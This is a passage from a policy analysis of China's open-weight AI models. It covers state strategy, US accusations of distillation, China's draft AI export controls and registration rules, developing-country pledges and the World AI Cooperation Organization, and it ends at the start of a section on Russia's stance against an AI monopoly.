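A closed developer could give its weights to Huawei privately, and publishing weights helps Nvidia too. Dell's page for Kimi K3, for example, lists a server with Nvidia's B300 chips as compatible. The advantage to China therefore depends on Chinese chipmakers gaining more from publication than Nvidia does. They probably do, because developers already write software for Nvidia's chips by default.

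How much Moonshot has relied on restricted American chips is also disputed. In July, the White House accused it of using banned Nvidia chips (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). If the accusation is right, K3 is weaker evidence that a Chinese developer can get around the chip controls with clever design.

### What the state wants from open models

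China's government supported open source before the country had strong language models to share. The five-year plan for 2021–2025 encouraged companies to open their software source code. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI+" plan, which made adopting AI throughout the economy the central aim of policy. The plan supports open-source communities, calls for ways to assess and reward contributions to them, and promises to help developing countries strengthen their AI capabilities.

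Open weights suit the domestic part of this policy because a factory can adapt a model to its own data. BOE, a display-panel maker, built its manufacturing model on Chinese open models, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). The government also wants models that no foreigner can switch off. Cheung and Wang argue that ministries, banks and the army need the weights to run models offline and train them further on classified data. But Beijing could meet that need without making the weights available to foreigners, by requiring Chinese companies to hand them over privately.

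The foreign policy is clearer in Xi Jinping's speech of 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced K3. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Xi called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" and for the prevention of "new historical injustice in AI", Scientific American reported. He had never attended the conference before. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) describes a new international organisation based in Shanghai and Xi's promise to provide AI as an "international public good".

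State media present this offer as the opposite of American control. Lim and Wen quote a commentary in which an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said China wanted to explore "another order" built on open-source AI. Xinhua wrote that Western companies' closed approach creates an oligopoly in which a few companies and nations monopolise the benefits of AI.

Some Chinese scholars expect open releases to bring China influence. The law professor Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei argued in June 2026 that countries receiving strong open models will also accept the technical standards and rules that come with them. Zhang called this "using technology to carry rules" and thought it more persuasive than exporting rules alone. They also noted that American law had no good way to block published weights. Their article shows that people close to Chinese policy debates think about openness strategically,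 but officials may not share its academic argument. A government that runs a Chinese model on its own machines can also ignore Chinese rules, since Beijing has no way to switch the model off.

### The distillation dispute

American officials say that part of what Chinese companies give away came from American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and other Chinese companies of distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, made a similar charge in an official memorandum.

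Kratsios became more specific after the release of K3. On 22 July he said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop the model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory against six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies believed that these companies had extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, since 2024, and that the Chinese government was likely aware of it. CyberScoop quotes the agencies' description of distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

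China's Commerce Ministry replied to the K3 accusation on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). Its spokesperson said that the charge had no evidence or legal basis, that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that the interval between American and Chinese releases was very short. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that after the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a common and neutral practice and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. This defence is somewhat at odds with the earlier denial, because if developers everywhere distil, Chinese companies presumably do too. The disagreement is then about whether they distilled American models on a large scale and without permission.

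Distillation is common, and DeepSeek openly used it to make smaller versions of R1. Several American companies and government agencies have accused the same Chinese companies of using it on a much larger scale. The American companies compete with those they accuse, and the agencies serve a government that is considering sanctions, but their agreement still makes it likely that some large-scale distillation took place. It is far less certain how much this contributed to the Chinese models.

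The number of tokens from American models is only a rough guide to how much they contribute to a Chinese model. Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max on 36 trillion tokens, so even 36 billion tokens from American models would equal a thousandth of that. But a small amount of well-chosen data can matter a great deal late in training, when developers teach a model to reason or write code.

Because of the June withdrawal, the public had access to Fable for only about eighteen days before Moonshot announced K3. That was enough time for Fable to influence the last stages of K3's training, but hardly all of the training for a model this large. Older Claude models had been available for much longer. In *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, Chan (2026) considers distillation a real problem but argues that the narrow gap between K3 and the best American models is hard to explain by distillation alone.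 He also credits the talent and resources that China has put into AI.

If distillation contributes even a moderate share of the capability of China's open-weight models, American companies are helping to fund their free competitors. Distillation also makes the follower partly dependent on the leader, because a company cannot distil a model that does not exist yet. The agencies' claim that the Chinese government is aware of the distillation is weak evidence of a directed strategy, since a government can know what its companies are doing without having ordered it.

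### Strategy or convenience?

Cheung and Wang call Beijing's support for open weights a calculated strategy. Lim and Wen more cautiously write that the difference between mostly closed American models and mostly open Chinese ones is "not necessarily by geopolitical design". Both can be right, because the government may have found a use for a practice the companies had started for their own reasons.

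The funding mostly suggests a commercial motive. Moonshot raised more than $2 billion in May 2026 and is preparing to list its shares, according to Outlook Business, so investors are paying much of the cost and expect a return. The "AI+" plan's rewards for open-source contributions are closer to paying developers to publish. Large payments to developers that would otherwise have sold their models would be strong evidence of a state strategy, but Cheung and Wang, who argue that there is such a strategy, don't report any.

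Company managers also seem to make the decisions, since the companies' choices match their different commercial positions much better than they match a single plan. If Beijing were directing a campaign to reduce American companies' revenue, it would have good reason to make ByteDance publish Doubao's weights, and it would not have left Alibaba's engineers and managers to argue over API income.

Zhang and Xu valued published weights because Washington could not easily block them. Moonshot's licence gives up some of that protection because it involves contracts with American cloud companies. Interconnected explains that the US government could use sanctions or its powers over foreign technology deals against such a contract far more easily than against a download. Moonshot accepted this risk to earn money from hosts. A government that cared most about getting the model past American regulators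 would have preferred K2's licence.

Moonshot has asked for more in return for its models as they have improved, as a commercial developer would be expected to. But it still publishes its best model, K3.1 Pro, although it could probably earn more from each customer by keeping it closed. The reason could still be commercial, because Moonshot doesn't have enough compute to serve all those customers itself. That explanation would become much weaker if Moonshot obtained enough chips and kept publishing on the same terms.

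There is better evidence of a state strategy in what Beijing allows. The government controls information closely at home, yet it has let companies publish models that cannot be withdrawn once released. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, was surprised that it still permitted the release of a model as capable as K3. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that the risk looked small from China because most people lack the compute to run such models on a scale that would threaten Chinese security, and the United States, which has the compute, already has stronger models. This argument weakens as Chinese models approach the frontier and become cheaper to run.

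## Where does China stop sharing?

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including those behind the country's largest models. Under the draft, Chinese companies could still sell foreigners access to their models and could publish weights with little delay. Private transfers would face stricter rules, so a company would find it easier to publish a large model's weights than to license them to one foreign buyer.

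### From the June talks to the October draft

Chinese officials had been privately discussing restrictions with companies since June. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, the Commerce Ministry led the talks, and the companies included Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Reuters reported on the talks on 7 July. According to a summary of that report by the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), officials were considering export restrictions or licences for both closed and open-weight models, and might make leaking a Chinese company's model technology an offence under the National Security Law.

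Accounts differ on what worried the officials. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* cites two people involved in the talks, who described an effort to stop Western companies from acquiring Chinese technology and leading start-ups. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, stresses the hacking abilities of the newest Chinese models and compares the plan with the American order against Anthropic. The October draft contains measures against both dangers.

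The worry about acquisitions arose from the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese regulators began an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026. Rong (2026), in the Chinese magazine article *No Getting Away Now: China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, sees the case as an important reason for the new controls. A rule against publishing weights would not have prevented the purchase, which concerned ownership of the company and its technology.

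Chinese legal scholars were meanwhile debating how strict the controls should be. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable, Chen Bing proposed dividing models into three tiers. Gradient Flow stressed that the roundtable's proposal was unofficial, with options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

Xi Jinping's speech in July left open where China will stop sharing. He called for openness, but also for more awareness of risk and for AI that is secure and controllable. Webster (2026) concluded in August, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, that Beijing wanted both and had not decided how to balance them. Heads of Chinese laboratories said at the time that they had felt no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

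### A registration duty and a draft catalogue

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. Technologies not listed can be exported freely, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. The ministries revise the catalogue from time to time. In July 2025 they removed controls on traditional Chinese architectural techniques and added controls on some methods of making battery materials and extracting lithium and gallium.

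On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which opened another revision of China's export control catalogue for public comment until 15 November. Xinhua's *Two Ministries Seek Comments on Revising the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted for Export* (2026) reproduces the official text. The draft would add 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. Its bans and licence requirements are not binding until the ministries adopt the revised catalogue.

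The announcement also requires exporters of listed technologies to register with the Commerce Ministry before transferring ownership abroad, licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, or letting a foreign party become the technology's owner or controller. The ministry can add other cases by notice. The requirement took effect at once, covers exports already under way on 16 October, and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. Exporters must identify themselves, the recipient and the country, and describe the technology, its intended use and the expected price.

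Registration is less strict than a licence requirement, since the announcement lists no grounds for refusing it. But it lets the ministry learn in advance who will receive what. The rule on foreign owners would have given officials early notice of a deal like Meta's purchase of Manus. The announcement does not list open release as a separate case, but publishing weights under a licence such as MIT plausibly counts as licensing the technology, because the licence permits use abroad.

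### Which models would need a licence?

According to Rong, the draft would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or weights;
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so it easily meets the second test. It probably met the third at its release, when Moonshot ranked it behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, though newer models may have surpassed it since.

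K3 may well fall short of the compute threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each active weight, and K3 uses about 104 billion weights at a time. If Moonshot trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max, training would have taken about 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, less than a quarter of the threshold. K3 would need about 160 trillion tokens to reach it. This estimate leaves out some of the later training, but a limit on compute alone could miss a very large model that uses only a small share of its weights at once.

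The parameter test has the opposite weakness, because it measures a model's size regardless of its quality. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, falls below the limit, but Rong places it in the world's top ten, so the ranking test would cover it. The ranking test also adjusts as the frontier advances, whereas the two fixed thresholds will cover more and more ordinary models unless the ministries raise them. The Commerce Ministry has promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced.

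A high score on these tests leads only to a licence requirement. The outright bans depend on a model's data or use. Rong lists bans on models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", and on high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work. The draft is therefore less strict than the strictest option in the summer's debate, which would have kept models in China because they were the most capable.

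Cyber technology is an exception, but the scope of that exception is unclear. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and would require a licence for AI that helps find software vulnerabilities. A good general-purpose coding model can do some of both. If officials applied the ban to every such model, few strong Chinese models could leave the country, whereas a ban only on specialised tools would barely affect open-weight releases. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) noted that, while the draft was pending, anyone could download Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the strongest open model in cyber capabilities that month.

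### How a restricted model may leave China

China's Commerce Ministry said the decisive question is whether restricted technology leaves China (CCTV News, *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on Revising the Catalogue*, 2026).

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, website, app or other online service | No export licence |
| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | No export licence |
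| As weights or papers that are already public | Outside the controls |
| As a new open-weight release | Automatic licence or similar simplified procedure |
| On the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| As a private installation on a foreign customer's servers | Export licence |

The ministry does not treat API access as a transfer, because the weights stay on the developer's computers. In June, the US government did the opposite and treated foreigners' access to Fable 5 as an export. China's exemption protects the companies' API income and leaves them able to cut off a customer, but it does not stop foreign developers from distilling Chinese models through the same APIs.

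The exclusion for published technology covers K3, whose weights have been public since July. Rong concludes that the new rules will not in substance restrict K3 or the open versions of Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also has more than 2 trillion weights, but it is closed and therefore not exempt. The exclusion presumably covers only what a company has published, so Moonshot's unpublished data and training methods would still be subject to control.

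A new model is not yet public when its developer decides to release it, so the exclusion cannot cover it. The ministry promises automatic licences or similar simplified procedures for these releases, under which companies can mostly export as soon as they report. The developer would still have to file, so the ministry would know about the model before foreigners could download it. If officials stopped granting licences automatically, they could hold back the next model.

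The draft treats hardware similarly. A Chinese company that builds and runs its own data centre abroad can use the simplified procedure. According to Rong, it would need a licence to export the complete hardware and software plan for a centre with 10,000 AI chips, or to give a foreign customer the source code that manages such a centre. Chinese firms could sell finished chips but would need permission to transfer advanced chip designs. A foreign government could therefore use Chinese computing power quite easily, but could get the knowledge needed to build its own only with Beijing's consent.

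The ministry also promised easier terms for technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, the body China has set up to help other countries with AI. Beijing can use such terms to favour particular countries.

### DeepSeek and MiniMax register

On 22 October, six days after the announcement, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration process for both open release and overseas licensing. MiniMax's registration covers some recent models and some that it has yet to release, according to Cailian Press's *DeepSeek and MiniMax Complete Registration to Take AI Models Abroad* (2026). So a company can register a model before publishing it.

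The registration gave customers some reassurance, but it did not open a foreign market to DeepSeek. The company's models were already in use around the world, as ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) pointed out. The founder of a start-up that sells to foreign businesses told Cailian Press that smaller companies had previously held back abroad because they had to guess what the law allowed.

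The CCTV-linked account presented the registrations as proof that companies could carry on "as usual" (quoted in Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). Two quick registrations are weak evidence for that, because the government had good reason to process well-known companies fast while foreign customers were nervous, and then to publicise the result. DeepSeek's release of DeepInfer, the software it uses internally to run its models, is more persuasive. It published the software on 20 October, according to a related headline listed in Yicai's *DeepSeek and MiniMax Have Completed Open Release and Overseas Licensing* (2026). A company that expected a crackdown on openness would probably have waited.

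### Closing the frontier or managing releases?

Beijing may be preparing to close its best models as they catch up with American ones. The ranking test supports this interpretation because it singles out models for being close to the frontier. Officials also discussed restricting open weights in the summer. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the outflow, but is not doing so now. Rong adds a diplomatic motive, describing the control list as a bargaining chip in international talks on AI.

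The other interpretation is that the government wants open releases to continue under a predictable procedure but wants to stop foreigners from buying the companies and methods behind them. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese analysts who say companies can still export restricted technologies if they comply with the rules. The exemptions fit this interpretation better than the first, because a government that mainly wanted to keep capable models at home would be unlikely to promise nearly automatic approval for publishing them worldwide.

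The timing of releases also favours the second interpretation so far. Moonshot took 11 days to publish K3's weights in July, before the registration duty existed. It took at most 13 days with K3.1 Pro, which it announced a week after the duty began. This evidence comes from only one company, and Moonshot may have cleared the release with officials beforehand. Still, the new rules did not noticeably delay K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in China.

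Both interpretations may turn out to be right, at different times. A working registration system makes later restrictions easier, because officials will already know which models are coming and who wants them. For now, China seems not to share ownership of its AI companies, private copies of large closed models, or the unpublished methods used to make them.

The final catalogue will be better evidence than the draft. If the ministries keep simplified approval for open releases and set no ceiling on capability, that will support the second interpretation. If they exclude the top ten models from simplified approval, or reserve it for members of China's new organisation, they will have begun to close the frontier. Officials could also discourage a release informally, without a public refusal. In that case, the wait between a model's first sale and the publication of its weights should lengthen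 at several companies at about the same time.

A single closed model would be weak evidence that Beijing had restricted sharing, since ByteDance or Alibaba could withhold its best model for commercial reasons. The clearest sign of a restriction would be if a company that gains from publishing, such as Moonshot, tried to release a model and could not get permission.

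## What do capacity-building pledges deliver?

China has promised developing countries help with AI at least once a year since 2023. In July 2026, Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places, six regional centres and a weather-warning system for 30 countries, all within five years. So far, official accounts mostly document agreements and a new organisation that was not yet fully operating in November 2026. Many developers in poorer countries use Chinese models, but companies such as Alibaba published those models for their own reasons, and anyone can download them without a pledge or treaty.

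### From the 2023 initiative to the 2025 plan

Xi proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. Cheung and Wang quote its passage on developing countries, which calls for cooperation and assistance to close gaps in AI and in the capacity to govern it. The passage names no donor, amount or deadline.

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity building. China had promoted it, and it passed by consensus, as Xi recalled in his speech *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026). Consensus means that no government, including the United States, insisted on a vote. But such resolutions are recommendations and don't oblige any member to send money, teachers or computers.

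China's Foreign Ministry released an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan in September 2024. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) describes it as a programme to share open-weight models, technical expertise and digital infrastructure with developing countries. The models were the easiest part to promise, because Chinese companies were already publishing them.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity" (*Global AI Governance Action Plan*, 2025). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has the text on its website. China Daily reported that Premier Li Qiang offered at the same conference to work with other countries on software, hardware and open source. Li also proposed a new international organisation for AI, which was founded a year later.

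When Xi listed China's contributions to global AI governance in July 2026, he named the UN resolution, the 2024 plan, a further cooperation initiative and the new organisation. He did not say how many people China had trained or how much equipment it had supplied, and nothing on the list documents the delivery of money, staff, compute or training places. Some help may still have arrived, since China also supports individual countries through bilateral programmes.

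### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Representatives of 29 governments, including those of Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, signed the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Asia Society noted that no major Western democracy was among them. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

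An article-by-article analysis of the agreement by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, shows that WAICO may deal only with civilian AI. Its members are supposed to cooperate on capacity building and open-source software, and to coordinate their AI rules and technical standards. The organisation will also match supply and demand for AI among members. This could help a health ministry find a suitable diagnostic tool, but also help Chinese companies find customers, since few other members have much AI to sell.

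WAICO's money will come partly from the countries it is meant to help. Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's. The Council, where members take decisions, may adjust the scale for their level of development. It can also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, and WAICO can earn revenue from its projects. The Council still has to adopt the financial regulations that will set the details. Magliveras mentions no founding grant from China.

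The Council will try to decide by consensus. If that fails, a decision needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting, and two-thirds of all members must attend. With 38 members, at least 26 would have to attend, and if only 26 did and all of them voted, 18 votes would be enough. China could therefore lose a vote in an organisation it proposed and hosts, although most members will probably be reluctant to outvote the country they hope will supply the technology.

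The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Four days later, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first of 38 founding members to approve the agreement and that preparations for full operation were still under way. Magliveras warns of an awkward start if few others ratify it. With three members, two could hold a meeting, and if one of them abstained, the other could pass a decision alone.

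It is too early to expect much from WAICO, and what it delivers may be hard to measure later too. Veronika Blablová of the Central European Institute of Asian Studies wrote in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that little was known about WAICO's funding or projects. She thought it looked mostly like a container for work that China was already doing with individual countries. If she is right, some courses offered under WAICO's name may be ones that China would have offered anyway. Measuring what the organisation adds would require comparing the total amount of Chinese help before and after its founding.

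### Five thousand places and six centres

Xi announced the three numerical pledges the day after the signing. China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years, or 1,000 a year. If China divided them equally among the other 37 founding members of WAICO, each would get about 27 places a year. The offer is also open to developing countries outside WAICO. Xi did not say how long the programmes would last, so a seminar of a few days may count the same as a year of study. Twenty-seven well-trained officials could make a real difference to a small ministry, but a country needs far more people to build an AI industry.

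The six centres are for the African Union, the Arab League, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, and the main bloc of Latin American and Caribbean states, one each. BRICS is a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The African Union alone has 55 members, and Egypt belongs to three of the six groups. Xi gave no budget, staff or computing capacity for any centre.

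MAZU, the weather-warning system, should be the easiest pledge to check, because a national weather service either uses it or doesn't. It is also the pledge closest to ordinary development aid, since a country can benefit from storm warnings without its own AI engineers.

China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, published an eight-point action plan on the same day. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) lists the points: data, computing power, open-source sharing, applications, training, standards, safety governance and AI for the common good. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China’s Global South AI push* (2026) says the plan never names WAICO but is "unmistakably the new body's to-do list".

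Access to computing power would probably be the most expensive of the eight. Neither Xinhua's summary nor China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) gives an amount of money or compute for it. China is short of AI chips itself, and Moonshot or Zhipu can't use machines that it reserves for foreign universities, so it can be much more generous with courses than with compute.

The Commission also published ten case studies of Chinese AI cooperation abroad, the third such collection in three years. These are the closest thing to an official record of delivery. But the Commission presumably chose good projects, and the case studies don't show how many others stalled.

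At the BRICS summit in September 2026, Xi also proposed an AI open-source community for cooperation on language models, applications and technical training, according to *China’s AI push to the Global South* in CKGSB Knowledge, a Chinese business school's publication. That account gives no amounts or starting date, and the proposal overlapped with earlier ones. China had promised BRICS a cooperation centre in July, the eight-point plan already encouraged international open-source communities, and Russia promotes its own BRICS AI alliance.

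A BRICS community could still help protect access to open models. Developers mostly share these models through Hugging Face, an American company subject to American law. If Washington restricted the site, a library of models on servers in several BRICS countries would keep them available. Xi is not reported to have given this reason for the proposal.

The Chinese government, rather than a company, will presumably bear much of the cost of the July pledges, so the commercial motives that explain open-weight releases explain the pledges less well. The pledges would also be a weak way to attack American companies, because a seminar for officials takes no customers away from OpenAI. Goodwill, later sales of Chinese technology and a wish to help are more plausible motives, and they are compatible with each other.

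### Do rules travel with technology?

The pledges would matter more if they also spread China's rules. Cheung and Wang report that Zhang Huibin, the law professor who wrote of "using technology to carry rules", thinks recipients of open models will "naturally accept" those rules. His claim combines several kinds of influence that work in different ways.

A model's trained behavior spreads most easily. If a developer has trained a model to avoid a political subject, downloaded copies will avoid it too until someone retrains them. Technical conventions can also spread, because switching to another family of models takes work. But sharing weights is not enough to make a parliament copy Chinese AI law, because somebody also has to persuade the people who write laws and standards.

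Training programmes may do this better than models can. Michael Caster, who leads work on China at the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19, wrote in the CEIAS collection that institutions gradually shape what counts as good practice by training officials, setting technical standards and building networks. On this view, 5,000 places is not such a small number, because a country may have only a few dozen people who draft its AI rules, and China could invite all of them.

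American critics expect large effects. *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that the spread of Chinese regulatory standards would make it easier for Chinese companies to export AI models and costlier for American ones to compete. *How US Can Counter China’s Emerging Tech Trap* (Cronin) compares China's AI help to the "debt trap" that critics see in its lending for ports and railways. These are forecasts, and only what recipients do could provide evidence for them.

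Cheung and Wang compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), for which China began recruiting members in 2014. They argue that in both cases Beijing created an institution to supply something developing countries needed, and did so before Washington offered an alternative. The AIIB mainly offered development finance, while WAICO mainly offers access to models. They add that recipients already have WAICO's benefits, because developers have downloaded the models.

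That last point means the comparison gives Zhang weaker support. A development bank can make a borrower follow its rules on procurement or the environment before it pays the next instalment. A published model gives China no such leverage, and a country outside WAICO gets the same weights as a member. China can attach conditions only to what it can still withhold, such as training places, data-centre equipment or the easier technology-export terms that its Commerce Ministry has promised WAICO members.

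The AIIB started with $100 billion in authorised capital, and Britain, France and Germany joined it despite American objections. WAICO has no comparable funds or Western members. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China calls WAICO's offer more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts to found technology-governance bodies, which had not been particularly successful. She wants to see a broader range of countries sign before she believes it is gaining ground.

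China does not seem to rely on technology alone to spread its rules. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, finds that China's AI diplomacy is moving from infrastructure and its technical standards towards norms and institutions. China would have less reason to make this effort if recipients accepted its norms along with its technology.

### What African and Asian recipients do

Many African developers have adopted Chinese models for practical reasons rather than out of loyalty to China. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, a Carnegie Endowment study, argues that they choose models by cost, access and how much they can modify them. Her main example is Sunflower, a multilingual language model from Uganda built on Alibaba's Qwen 3. Its developer used Gemma, Google's open-weight model family, for newer work.

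The developer switched from Qwen to Gemma for practical reasons. Gemma's smaller models cost about as much to train as Qwen 3, but they need less compute to run and fit on phones. They can also handle speech, which matters in places where many people can't read well. Neither China's pledges nor American diplomacy plays any part in this account. If using Qwen had tied the developer strongly to Chinese technology, switching would have been harder.

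One Ugandan project can't represent a continent, and the example suits Munga's case for better American competition. Still, her wider figures show that Chinese models have a large following. Qwen has more than 150,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, compared with 83,000 for Google's models. But a derivative can be anything from a national language model to a compressed copy made in an afternoon, so the totals are a poor measure of how many organisations depend on Qwen.

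Singapore is a better test of Zhang's argument because, as Cheung and Wang report, it was the government's national AI programme that chose to build a recent model on Qwen. But Singapore has so far stayed out of WAICO, the organisation that is supposed to coordinate the rules. SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standard-setting for European organisations, lists 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), and Singapore is not among them.

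In Southeast Asia, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam joined WAICO, but Thailand and the Philippines had not when a review of the membership appeared in Ludovika, a Hungarian university publication. The Philippines has a long dispute with China over the South China Sea, but the review described Thailand's absence as puzzling because its relations with China are very good. All five countries can download the same Chinese model weights, so access to them can't explain why only some joined.

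Joining is also weak evidence that a government accepts Chinese norms. Developing Telecoms reports that membership carries no conditions about values or systems of government. A country can join for the training places and ignore the rest. If adopting a model spread its maker's norms, American norms should have spread too, since many government-backed projects build on Meta's Llama.

Uganda and Singapore are evidence against Zhang's "naturally", but they don't rule out a slower influence. Blablová suggests that WAICO may give China a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN. Cuba, Belarus and Russia often vote with China anyway, so their support wouldn't show that WAICO had any effect. Stronger evidence would be Kenya or Indonesia backing Chinese proposals on AI that they had previously opposed, or writing Chinese technical standards into their public contracts.

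### The American and Indian alternatives

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposes to export the "full stack" to partner countries. The package would include everything needed to use AI, from chips and data centres to models and applications, along with American standards. So Washington, too, hopes that countries that take its technology will adopt its rules. The US also leads Pax Silica, a coalition to secure supplies of chips, AI and critical minerals. Lim and Wen write that many analysts see WAICO as a rival to this coalition.

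| Offer | What a recipient gets | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese open weights | A model to run and adapt | Nobody, once the recipient has a copy |
| Chinese capacity building | Courses, regional centres, weather warnings | The Chinese government |
| American full-stack exports | Chips, models and software that work together | The suppliers and the US government, for services and future deliveries |
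| American open weights, such as Gemma | A model to run and adapt | Nobody, once the recipient has a copy |
| India's summit agenda | A hearing for its priorities | India supplies no technology through it |

The American package can save a government a lot of work fitting together parts from different suppliers. Its closed models were also still the strongest available in late 2026. But after the June 2026 withdrawal, buyers know that Washington may cut off access to such models at short notice. Blablová thinks that rapid changes in American policy may make China look like the more predictable partner. China's draft export controls should make buyers a little less confident of that, at least for models that Chinese companies haven't yet published.

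Price also works against the full stack. Osaji puts Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at $1.71 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at $11.25, more than six times as much. A buyer who needs the best possible answer may pay the difference, but a school system translating textbooks probably won't. The school system doesn't need a Chinese model, though, because Gemma is American and free to download. Gulf governments are also making offers in Africa.

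India offered influence over the agenda when it hosted the 2026 AI Impact Summit, the first in the series of international AI summits held in a developing country. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) argues that earlier high-level events sidelined the priorities of many developing countries, and that the Indian summit showed how to put them at the centre. The South Centre, a think tank founded by developing countries, wants to link the summit's results to the UN's new scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July.

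India was not on SESEC's list of WAICO members. India's summit and the UN talks let developing countries object to a few countries controlling AI without joining a Chinese-led organisation. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the same objection at WAICO's launch. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". His statement applies to China as well as the United States, though Chinese state media could use it against Washington.

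## What does Russia gain from opposing AI monopoly?

President Vladimir Putin has spoken against an AI monopoly since 2017, years before Chinese companies began to publish strong models. Russia has far less to share than China, and some Russian developers build on Chinese models. Opposing monopoly requires little of the government and helps it justify its control over AI at home, but there is hardly any sign that this position has won Russia customers abroad.

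### Putin's statements from 2017 to 2026

In a lesson broadcast to Russian schoolchildren on 1 September 2017, Putin said that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". According to *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017), he also said it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly, and promised that if Russia became the leader, it would share its know-how with the entire world, as it shares its nuclear technologies. Some news outlets took the first, better-known remark as a Russian ambition.

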